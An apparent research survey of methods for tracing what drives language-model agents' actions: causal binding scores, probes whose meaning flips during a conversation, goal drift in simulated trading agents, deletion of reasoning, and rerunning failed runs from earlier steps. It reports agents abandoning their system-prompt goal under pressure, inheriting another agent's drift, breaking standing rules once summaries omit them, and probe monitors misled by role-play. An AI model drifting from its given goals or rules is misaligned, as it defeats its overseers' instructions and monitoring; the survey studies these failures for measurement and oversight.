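A likelihood score doesn't show whether an irrelevant change would have affected the action just as much. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tests both kinds of change. Causal state binding means that the agent's action follows the information that should decide it and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. In simplified form, the score is

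binding = P(correct new action after a relevant change) − P(needless new action after an irrelevant change)

An agent that responds correctly to 95% of relevant changes and needlessly to 5% of irrelevant ones scores 0.90. An agent that never changes its action and one that responds to every change both score 0.

In the main test, the model chooses one of six codes, such as "option A", "veto" or "defer". Jia fixes the correct code before the model responds and does not show the model the scoring label. Across 57,816 responses, an agent with structured fields for reasons, memory and vetoes scored well above one with more random sampling and no such fields. Jia acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because the first agent had more of the relevant information.

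Removing the relevant field lowered accuracy by only 0.041 on average across four models. With Qwen2.5-32B, removing the decisive information more completely lowered accuracy from 0.998 to 0.037. Removing only the field probably left enough clues elsewhere in the prompt. Someone who deletes one message from an agent's history and sees no effect could easily conclude, wrongly, that the information in it didn't matter.

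Jia also gave two models the decisive field from a different case. GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong field 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-max 53.3%. With only the correct field as context, both models were always right. But the field contained the code for the action, so the experiment partly tests whether a model can copy an answer. Jia uses "causal" to refer to controlled changes in the prompt and makes no claim about the mechanism inside the model. The horizon is also very short, since the decisive information is in the prompt when the model chooses. A test for long runs would present that information at step 2 and ask for the action at step 9.

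There is some evidence that the score is useful outside these artificial choices. Jia tested whether six models could find the file that needed changing in 300 real software issues. A predictor of which answers would be right, based on the model's identity, its confidence and several other features, had an AUC of 0.873. Adding the binding score raised this to 0.935, and the improvement held when Jia left out any one model or any one software project. The test did not include fixing the issues.

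## Measurements of how influences change as a run gets longer

Most patching and probing experiments on tool-using agents measure an influence at one point in a run. An influence that is strong at step 2 may be weaker by step 40, or may affect the action through a different path. "Drift" is the usual word for such changes, but it covers three different things, and each needs its own control.

Suppose the refund agent handles forty customers in one long session, and its policy allows refunds only after two weeks.

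- **Its behaviour may change.** The agent refuses early refunds at first and grants them by the end. An early finding that the policy decides refunds is then wrong about the later ones. The control is to present the same request at both points, and to compare the session with one that lacks the suspected cause.
- **Its internal code for a concept may change.** A probe trained at the start to detect "a refund is due" may misread the agent's later activity, even if the agent decides exactly as before. The control is to test the old probe on late states with known labels, and to compare it with a probe trained on late states.
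- **The source of its behaviour may change.** The agent refuses early refunds throughout, at first because of the policy and later because it copies its own previous refusals. Deleting the policy would change its answer to the first customer but not to the fortieth. The control is to change one source while holding the other fixed, both early and late.

### Probes that flip during a conversation

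Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested an old probe on late states in Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers and gave the model each question followed by "Yes" and by "No". From the activity at the answer token, they trained a linear probe to separate correct answers from wrong ones. If φ is the probe's score for how factual an answer is, then

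margin = sum over questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, that question adds 3. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual.

The margin became negative when the researchers told the model in a short prompt that it was "opposite day" and showed it two false answers. The probe may have learned to detect whichever answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained another probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to follow the truth in both settings.

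They then gave the model two ready-made conversations as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers also changed, as these percentages of correct answers show.

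| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | 0 |

A monitor built on this probe would have accepted false claims about chakras. The code itself may not have changed, because the same probe still separated true from false on general questions. The model may instead have moved the chakra claims to the "true" side. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. When it argued both sides of the consciousness question in turn, the margin swung back and forth with the side it was taking. The margin changed much less after science-fiction stories, which are openly fictional.

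Two other results are better evidence that the meaning of a direction can change. When the researchers added a turn in which the model criticises its own answers about chakras, the margin on general questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. They also found a direction that pushes the model towards "yes" when applied just before the answer in an empty context. After the conversation, it pushed the model towards "no" on the chakra questions. Steering can therefore have the opposite effect later in a run from the one measured at the start. On the consciousness questions the effect kept its sign, so a check that succeeds in one long context may not hold in another.

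The steering experiment and the probe used different positions in the text, so the experiment does not show that the probed activity causes the answers. The study also covers only a few conversations. But a script written by another model shifted the probe's output about as much as a real conversation with Gemma did. Swapping an agent's history may therefore also change what a probe measures.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

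Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured changes of behaviour in agents that manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, sets one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. In each trading quarter, news articles and emails then press for the other goal without ever ordering the agent to change. Every stock serves one goal or the other, so the researchers can score purchases automatically:

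drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share spent on them with pressure

If the agent spends 80% of its budget on the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero.

Each condition used 20 random seeds and four models from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift reached 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift.

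In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift here, and drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, some with a temporary phase of more than 90,000 tokens. All the models were worse at selling the wrong stocks they already held than at not buying new ones.

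A longer temporary phase puts more text between the agent and its instructions and fills the history with more examples of the agent pursuing profit. To separate these two possible causes of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of it. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour.

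The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The test is also inherently ambiguous, since an agent that copies random strings makes no trades and gets the maximum drift score without pursuing the wrong goal.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models drift much less under the same pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then had each model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted during a 30-step run. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Across all the stock-trading takeover experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

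A model that takes over a run inherits a portfolio of the wrong stocks as well as the text. In one version of the experiment, several models spent all their new money correctly but kept the old holdings. Menon and colleagues score the current portfolio, so an agent can score badly even if every purchase it makes is right. If all the money is invested, drift equals the share in the wrong stocks. Handing over the same history with a portfolio free of the wrong stocks would show how much of the drift comes from the text.

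The choice of score also affects whether an agent's recovery shows up in the results. The 2025 score adds up purchases over the whole evaluation period, so an agent that misspends half its total budget and then corrects itself completely still scores 0.5. Under the newer score, that agent can return to zero.

In another experiment, the agent's prompt told it to pursue profit, and it did so until step 15. Its behaviour up to then could not show whether the prompt still influenced it. The researchers then rewrote the original prompt to demand low emissions and left the agent's history unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version with extended reasoning usually switched.

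For the models that carried on, the prompt may well have been the cause at step 1 but no longer by step 16. The history seems to have replaced it as the cause, although the pressure messages also encouraged profit-seeking after the change. Repeating the test without those messages, and changing the prompt at several steps, would show when the prompt stopped driving their behavior.

A test at the start of a run does not reliably predict how readily a model will inherit drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt straight away, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 family models, but it was also among the models that most readily inherited drift.

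An instruction can also lose its influence because it is no longer in the context. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that agents obeyed standing rules while the rules were visible but broke them after a summary of the history left them out. Chen also found that this effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for hard safety norms.

### When a file replaces the reasoning

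Once the support agent has saved a conclusion in a file, such as a refund's due date, deleting the reasoning behind it may make no difference, because the influence now comes from the file.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, studied this in DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they used as an agent for coding, office, security and web tasks. They deleted earlier reasoning from its history but kept its actions and the results. If Z stands for the records that remain and W for the deleted reasoning, deletion makes no difference when

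P(next action | Z, W) = P(next action | Z)

at every point the agent could reach. They also prove a limit for cases where this is only nearly true. If deletion shifts at most a fraction ε of the probability between possible actions at each step, the chance that the run goes differently within K steps can be kept to 1 − (1 − ε)ᴷ by matching the random choices in the two runs. With ε = 0.01 and K = 50, this is about 40%, so even tiny changes can add up over a long run.

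One study examined 265 points in runs of 31 tasks to see when reasoning still mattered. At 52 of these points, some conclusion existed only in the agent's reasoning. The agent later repeated a derivation, reasoned further or made a new plan in 67.3% of these cases, compared with 36.2% of cases where everything was already on record. When points from the same task were compared, the difference was 19.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 37.1). Timing may explain part of the difference, because early in a run the agent has recorded less and has more of the task left in which to change its plan.

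The controlled experiments avoid this problem because they start from a fixed point. In an office task, the reasoning the researchers kept clearly affected the final score.

| Reasoning kept | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest | 0.872 |
| All except the latest | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

In another set of continuations, deleting all the reasoning gave a score of 0.815, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning left the score at exactly 0.759.

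This is consistent with the file having taken over, but the agent also produced two and a half times as much new reasoning after the deletion, so it may have worked out some of the conclusions again without the file. Deleting the file as well would help settle this. If either carrier is enough on its own, the score should fall only when both are gone.

Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test by hiding an error message from an agent. When the agent could see the message, it edited the code next in all nine trials. When they hid the message, the agent reran the command in all nine and got the same error. Hiding the message therefore changed the next action every time, but the agent recovered the information one step later.

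By contrast, deleting all earlier reasoning throughout 80 whole tasks raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100, mostly because of the security tasks. Deleting more reasoning also did not always have a larger effect. Removing a random 10% of reasoning tokens cut the total input by 60.5%, while removing 20% cut it by 44.0%. The paper attributes this to changes in what the agent did next, although chance differences between runs may also contribute.

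They also trained a probe that predicted whether the agent would need to reason again, with an AUC of 0.844. The probe read the activity of a different model, Qwen3.5 9B, as that model processed the agent's history. The result therefore shows that the history contains information about what the agent will do, but not where the acting agent carries the influence.

### Similar hidden states in repeated runs

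Another approach is to run the same task many times and measure when the runs start to look alike. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had a Llama-3.1-70B agent that could search and retrieve documents answer 100 questions, ten times each. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. They took the hidden state at the end of step 4 (the activity in one middle layer at the last token) and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs.

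They compared this with how much the total number of steps varied:

variation = standard deviation of step counts / mean step count

Across the 94 questions with enough data, the correlation between hidden-state similarity and variation in run length was −0.35, so questions with more similar hidden states tended to have runs of more similar length. The relationship is modest. A linear prediction from similarity accounts for about 12% (0.35²) of the variance between questions in how much run length varies.

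Similarity at step 4 did not significantly predict whether the runs agreed on an answer, and it was no lower for questions that the agent consistently got wrong (0.932) than for those it usually got right (0.903). Its correlation with run length was −0.57 on easy questions but close to zero (−0.02) on hard ones. The correlation reached −0.65 in Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.83 when Llama answered questions from another benchmark. These two are the strongest values among several layers or steps, so they probably overstate the typical relationship.

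Even a perfect correlation would not show that similar hidden states make behaviour stable. Suppose half the questions have one obvious source, which every run finds. The runs then have similar hidden states because they have read the same text, and similar lengths because they have the same work left to do. For the other half, each run finds different documents, so both the states and the lengths vary between runs. Across the questions, similar hidden states would predict similar lengths even if editing the hidden states changed nothing.

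Much of the observed link between hidden-state similarity and variation appears to arise from overlap in the texts that the runs had retrieved. This overlap predicted variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After the researchers controlled for it, the correlation between hidden-state similarity and variation was 0.09, not distinguishable from zero.

They also kept the earlier history fixed and added a sentence at step 3, which was either neutral filler or an instruction to commit to a strategy.

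| Added text | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 |
| Neutral filler | 0.979 | 0.132 |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 |

The filler increased similarity but did not reduce variation, which suggests that greater similarity is not enough to stabilise behaviour. Variation seems to have increased slightly, though that could be chance. The instruction reduced variation compared with the filler, but it differed in content and tone as well as in its effect on the hidden states. Mehta and Datta also steered the hidden state directly on five questions. Variation fell on two and stayed the same or rose slightly on the other three.

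### Redrawing the final diagnosis

Separate runs can differ both in what the agent has read and in what it does next. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) removes the first difference by fixing the history. It uses AgentClinic, a simulation in which a language model plays a doctor who questions a patient, may order tests and then gives a diagnosis. The researchers stopped each run just before the diagnosis and had the same model produce that turn ten times. They did this for ten runs in each of 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

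| Model | All ten graded the same | Between 20% and 80% correct | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% | 0.887 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 61% | 17% | 0.948 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% | 0.994 |

The last column estimates how well any method could predict success from the history alone. For GPT-5-mini, about a third of the histories left the result highly uncertain, so whether the diagnosis was right depended heavily on the final draw. If such a history gave an even chance of success and the run then failed, Shen and colleagues' measure would assign a loss of 0.5 to the last turn. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the interview nearly always determined the result. The same case could still succeed in one run and fail in another, so the differences that decided the result must mostly have arisen before the final draw.

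Ten draws can make a history look more settled than it is. If the true chance of a correct diagnosis is 90%, all ten draws will be correct about 35% of the time. Draws can also receive the same grade when their diagnoses differ, because all wrong diagnoses are graded alike.

A test result can appear in a history that always leads to the right diagnosis without having influenced that diagnosis. Gill and colleagues reran the cases without letting the model order tests, and found no statistically clear drop in success of more than 10 percentage points in 83% of cases for GPT-5-mini, 72% for Qwen3-Next-80B and 62% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Smaller drops could have gone unnoticed, but in many of these cases the model could probably reach the diagnosis from its medical knowledge and what the patient said.

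## Re-executing failed agent runs from an earlier step

Redrawing a final diagnosis shows how much was still undecided at the last turn. An investigator who wants to know where a failure came from can apply the same procedure to any earlier step k:

- Restore everything as it was just before step k.
- Change the step, or let the agent draw it again.
- Let the agent and its environment continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
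- Compare how often the run fails with and without the change.

Changing an earlier step and re-executing the run from there measures the change's total effect, because the later steps are generated again in response to it. Restoring the earlier state is often the hardest part in practice, and several published methods don't compare the results with unchanged reruns.

### Restoring the run

Taking the support agent back to the moment before step 2 requires more than the text of the conversation.

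| What to restore | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Messages, standing instructions and tool descriptions | The agent decides from different information |
| The model and its settings | A different agent makes the decision |
| Files, databases and other effects of earlier tool calls | The order already shows a refund that the agent hasn't issued yet |
| Running programs and what they hold in memory | A program keeps working with data from the failed run |
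| Positions in streams of random numbers | A tool fails at a different moment than in the original run |

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needed more than message logs to re-run failures from an earlier step, so it collected new failed runs and saved a checkpoint after every step. For a group of agents that solve maths problems together, the checkpoint needed only the conversation, the agents' configuration and the model settings, because the agents changed nothing outside the conversation. Adding checkpoints to that system still took about a thousand lines of code and a few days of work.

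When an agent edits files, the investigator can also rebuild the state by rerunning the recorded commands. Shen and colleagues did this for a coding agent. After each command, they compared the output with the original, ignoring differences such as timestamps, and checked that the same files had changed. The rebuilt run matched throughout in 70 of 94 cases. They discarded the others, whose commands printed values that vary from run to run. Discarding these runs is safer than continuing from a wrong state, but it may exclude the runs in which chance in the environment mattered most.

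Restoration can also fail without raising an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, but at first this had no effect because the program was still using the databases in its memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. In their earlier test with randomly failing tools, the restored runs often diverged from the live run but always received the same final grade, because the script retried each tool until it worked. Checking only the final grade would have missed the divergence. They want every such study to report how often an unedited restored run agrees with the live one, and found no such figure for Causal Agent Replay, *CausalFlow* or *DoVer*.

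### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

The model is another source of variation. The investigator can feed the model's recorded messages back in through step k, but the messages after that are new and can differ between reruns even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

As Shah explains, the cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions inside the network. If "refund" and "refuse" have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the run then follows from that word. Some current models don't let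 users set the temperature.

A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed avoids the batch problem. In a small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls exactly. A hosted model at temperature 1 reproduced none of four calls, even with identical requests and the same seed. The provider may have ignored the seed. There were few calls to compare because a rerun soon diverges from the original, and its requests then no longer match the recorded ones.

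With a hosted model, then, an investigator usually can't replay one run exactly and has to compare proportions over many reruns.

### Redrawing the agent's own choices

Shah's open-source tool, Causal Agent Replay, is built around such proportions. It offers five interventions, shown here with examples from the refund agent:

- Redraw the action, to see whether the agent approves the refund again.
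- Force an action, such as a refusal.
- Replace a tool's result, for example with a report that the parcel arrived on time.
- Edit the history, for example by deleting the staff note.
- Switch to another model from that step on.

Attribution starts from the first of these because it changes only the random draw. The tool reports the proportion of continuations with bad outcomes and its Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples. It also reports a bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the results, for the change from the recorded run. If 8 of 20 continuations fail, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.22 to 0.61. If 80 of 200 fail, it narrows to 0.33 to 0.47.

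Resampling an early step also resamples the later ones, so Shah's rule selects the latest step with a clear effect. In a three-step simulation where the middle step decided the outcome, the tool correctly identified that step, and resampling the last step had no significant effect.

### A failure that takes two mistakes

In Shah's second simulation, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Both went wrong in the recorded run.

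| Steps held as recorded | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Holding a step as recorded adds 0.21 to the probability of failure if the other step is still open, and 0.70 if the other step is already held. The Shapley value averages the two:

share of each step = (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = (1 − 0.09) / 2 = 0.455

The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The estimates summed to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91.

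As in the refund run, testing the steps one at a time would overstate the total. Each step appears to have an effect of 0.7 when the other is held fixed, for a total of 1.4. If later steps are free to change, redrawing the first step also redraws the second, and the effects become 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second.

These simulations test whether the estimator recovers a known answer. They can't show how accurate the tool is on real agents, where the state may not restore properly and the outcome may be hard to judge. Shah's demonstrations with language models use simulated tools that always respond reproducibly.

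### Restarting a coding agent from real states

Shen and colleagues applied the procedure to more realistic work. Their agent, based on Qwen3.6-27B, had up to 100 steps to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, and succeeded if its fix passed the project's own tests. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each, solving 77 every time and never solving 28. The researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it solved between two and six times. If an agent never solves a task, no step can lower its chance of success.

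Researchers restarted 47 failed runs from many points, beginning with eight continuations at each point and adding more where the chance of success seemed to drop. This took 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 per run. They looked for a point of no return, after which the upper confidence limit on the chance of success stays below 0.15. Eight failures in eight continuations are too few to establish this, because the limit is still 0.25, but 24 failures in 24 lower it to 0.10. They found such a point in all 47 runs.

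Each continuation had only as many steps as the original run had left at that point. A low chance of success near the end can therefore mean that the agent has too few steps left, even if it has made no further mistakes.

Restarting once a new attempt was more likely to succeed than continuing would have raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. But finding that point takes hundreds of continuations, and anyone who only wants the bug fixed would do better to run new attempts instead. The measurements seem more useful as a benchmark for less compute-intensive ways to decide when to restart.

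### Counting any correction that works

Other methods insert a better action instead of redrawing the agent's own. In *CausalFlow*, a language model proposes K small corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them rescues the run. If each correction has an independent probability p of being followed by success, the step gets blamed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each rerun succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% with one correction, 27% with three and 65% with ten. The 10% success rate could come entirely from luck in the later steps. The experiments use K = 3 corrections per step, so in a 20-step run, corrections that had no effect would still make about five steps look responsible.

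The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | How the outcome was decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | Predicted |
| MBPP, short programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Program run on tests |
| SealQA Hard, web search | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | Predicted |
| MedBrowseComp, medical search | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | Predicted |

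A language model predicted the outcome of corrected runs that no program could execute, so 354 of the 555 repairs are based on predicted outcomes. In a manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two search benchmarks, 90.9% of those with a clear answer were correct on one benchmark and 86.2% on the other. The MBPP counts are inconsistent, since 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 tasks listed.

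The method requires the agent to write its steps in a structured format. On GSM8K, this lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%. On MBPP, a simpler method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole program, repaired 80.3% of failures, nearly twice as many as the structured method. A method can therefore repair a failed run without identifying where it went wrong.

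The paper reports a precision of 0.68 to 0.84 for the steps it marks as responsible. However, it marks a step because some correction to that step rescues the run, and it uses the same criterion to count the mark as correct. The figures might show how often a rescue holds up on a second check, but they aren't independent evidence that the marked steps are responsible.

### Corrections from a model that knows the answer

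The model that proposes corrections in *CausalFlow* receives the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp, but rose slightly on the other two benchmarks. So some of the apparent successes on the search tasks probably came from information that the agent could not have had at the corrected step.

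*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar corrections to produce training data. An analyser model reads the failed run, the error messages and the correct solution. It corrects the first step and reruns the rest, then does the same for the second step, and so on until a run succeeds. The last step it corrected becomes the label.

This search makes one attempt per step, which biases it toward early steps. Suppose the real mistake is at step 6, and reruns from any earlier step succeed 20% of the time by luck. The search then has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of wrongly labelling one of the five earlier steps as the mistake.

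A correction to a step that didn't cause the failure can also contain a hint. If the analyser changed the support agent's greeting to "I'll check whether your parcel is more than two weeks late before offering a refund", the run would probably succeed, and the greeting would be wrongly identified as the cause of the failure. The analyser is instructed to make minimal corrections that don't reveal the full solution, but even a hint this small could change the outcome.

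Zhang and colleagues also start from successful runs. They corrupt a randomly chosen step, rerun the steps after it, and label the corrupted step if the run now fails. These labels are more trustworthy because the mistake was planted, although some reruns might have failed without it, and artificial mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems. The researchers used them to train AgenTracer-8B, a model that predicts the responsible step from a log without rerunning anything. On runs kept out of training, and without access to the right answer, its prediction matched the label in 18.9% of coding runs, 57.6% of maths runs and 35.6% of general agent tasks. The base model scored 1.2%, 13.0% and 15.3%. Training clearly improved the model's agreement with the labels, but the test labels come from the same procedures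 and share their errors. Giving the model's feedback to other agent systems improved their results by 4.8 to 14.2%, so the feedback is useful even if it doesn't always identify the right step.

### Testing a suspected mistake

Ma and colleagues treat a suspected mistake as a hypothesis to test. They work mainly with a system in which a coordinating agent makes a plan and gives instructions to others that browse the web or read files. The method, called DoVer, has four stages:

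- Split the failed run into separate attempts wherever the coordinator made a new plan.
- Ask a language model to name a likely mistake in each attempt.
- Have a model rewrite the plan or instruction at that point.
- Restore the run there, insert the new text and let the system continue, three times in all.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction in at least two reruns but made little progress. The remaining cases are partly validated or inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the new instruction. All figures except the number of attempts are percentages.

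| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, web tasks | 72 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| GSMPlus, school maths | 198 | 49.0 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

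An inconclusive category is an improvement over a yes-or-no test. In one case, the edit was an instruction for the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead. The rerun's failure therefore does not show whether the suspected mistake was real. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive.

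A refutation also applies only to the edit that was tested. In a task about train times, the model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file, which the agent had already opened. The agent followed the new instruction and opened the file again, but the run still failed. This is good evidence against that diagnosis, but a different instruction at the same step might have worked.

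*DoVer* does not try to identify a single cause of failure. The failed runs on AssistantBench and GAIA averaged between 2.5 and 4.0 edited attempts, and Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each repair the same task. As in *CausalFlow*, the model that writes the edits has access to the correct answer.

### Would the run have succeeded anyway?

Two successes out of three can also happen by chance. If the system succeeds in 30% of reruns with no edit, a useless edit will be "validated" 22% of the time. Ma and colleagues compared their method with two others that criticise the final answer, and neither of those rescued any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. That suggests acting earlier helps, but rerunning from the same point without an edit would be a more direct control.

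*Repair or Resample?* (2026) finds that regenerating a whole task mixes the effect of a repair with ordinary variation in outcomes. It recommends keeping the history before the intervention fixed and checking whether the original cause of the failure is gone. Fixing the history removes only part of the variation, because the later steps are still random. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe REFLECT, a method that adds two useful controls, a placebo message and a repair inserted at the wrong step.

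The right control depends on the question. In the four-step refund example, forcing a refusal at step 2 has an effect of 12 percentage points when compared with a fresh decision by the agent, and 60 when compared with the recorded approval.

Redrawing can also miss a mistake the agent makes consistently, just as resampling can't test a reasoning step the model always writes the same way. If the staff note leads the agent to approve the refund 99% of the time, redrawing step 2 shows almost no effect, while inserting a refusal makes the run succeed. But insertion can give credit to an action the agent would never have chosen. For a consistent mistake, it seems better to delete the note and let the agent decide again, which tests the suspected cause without supplying the correct action.

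### Cost and actions that cannot be undone

Testing every step soon takes a lot of compute. Running 20 continuations from each step of a 30-step run means 600 continuations and about 9,300 new steps. Estimating Shapley values from 100 random orders, with 20 reruns per combination, would take about 60,000 reruns. Shah's tool therefore stops at a preset budget. The main experiments in *CausalFlow* cost only about 15 cents per repair, but the tasks were fairly short and most of the outcomes were predicted.

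Rerunning the refund agent 20 times on a live payment system could send 20 refunds, which may cost more than the model fees. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) point out that a wrong write or a deletion uses few tokens but can do a lot of harm. They therefore record risk separately from computing cost and distinguish correctable actions from irreversible ones.

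Simulated tools prevent this harm, but they have to answer requests that never came up in the original run. If the agent asks the carrier for proof of delivery only in the rerun, the log contains no answer, and the simulator's invented reply may determine the outcome. The real carrier could answer, but its records may have changed since the failure. Liu and Li conclude that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing services limit how precise these comparisons can be, and that text history alone can't replace snapshots and random seeds. Operators who want to use this method therefore have to save snapshots and seeds before a failure occurs.

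## Experiments that randomise when to intervene

Another kind of experiment randomises interventions while the agent works, so it needs no snapshots of earlier states. The experimenter flips a coin at each step to decide whether to intervene, then lets the run continue to its end. Over many runs, comparing outcomes after heads and after tails at the same kind of step gives the average effect of intervening there.

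Randomising matters because people usually intervene when something already looks wrong. If a support team reviews refunds only when the customer sounds angry, the reviewed runs may end worse than the others even if the reviews help. Adjusting for such warning signs can fail when earlier interventions have affected them. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, give the example of a drug for anaemia in kidney patients. Doctors give higher doses to patients with fewer red blood cells, but earlier doses raise the number of cells. Adjusting for the cell count removes part of the effect of the earlier doses, while leaving it out mixes the effect of later doses with the effect of the patients' illness.

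### Micro-randomised trials

Health researchers call the coin-flip design a micro-randomised trial. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for testing the near-term effects of phone prompts. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues) explains it with HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Five times a day for six weeks, the app randomises whether to suggest some activity, giving 210 decisions per person. This design can show when a suggestion helps, whereas an ordinary trial would show only whether the app works as a whole. It also needs fewer participants, because it can compare the same person with and without a suggestion.

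The near-term outcome might be the number of steps in the next hour, but the app is meant to build a lasting habit. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, therefore estimated how suggestions in the first five weeks affected the average daily step count in week 6, using data from 37 participants. The average suggestion added 69 steps a day (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). When Qian let the effect change steadily over time, the first suggestion added 344 steps (−74 to 761), and the effect fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision point (the interval for this change was −7.5 to 0.7). The earliest suggestions may have mattered most, even though they were furthest from the outcome, but all three intervals include zero.

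### A coin flip at every tool call

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, November 2026) applied this design to language-model agents. In two of its three experiments, the agent proposes a tool call and a fair coin flip determines whether a stronger model reviews the call or it goes ahead without review. The run then continues, with a new coin flip at the next proposed call. The method needs only the recorded history, the coin flips and the final outcome.

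Randomising which calls are reviewed measures the effect of the review, which is different from the effect of the call. If review makes no difference, the call may have been harmless, the reviewer may have missed the mistake, or the agent may have corrected it later anyway. The result is also an average over many runs, so it can't show why one run failed.

The effect of one intervention, given everything recorded before the coin flip, is called a blip. If h is that history and Y is the final outcome, then

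b(h) = average Y with a review now, given h − average Y without a review now, given h

This is a total effect, like the effects that re-execution measures, so it depends on what happens at later coin flips. Vansteelandt and Joffe's version assumes no further interventions, but Sawarni and colleagues allow other continuations.

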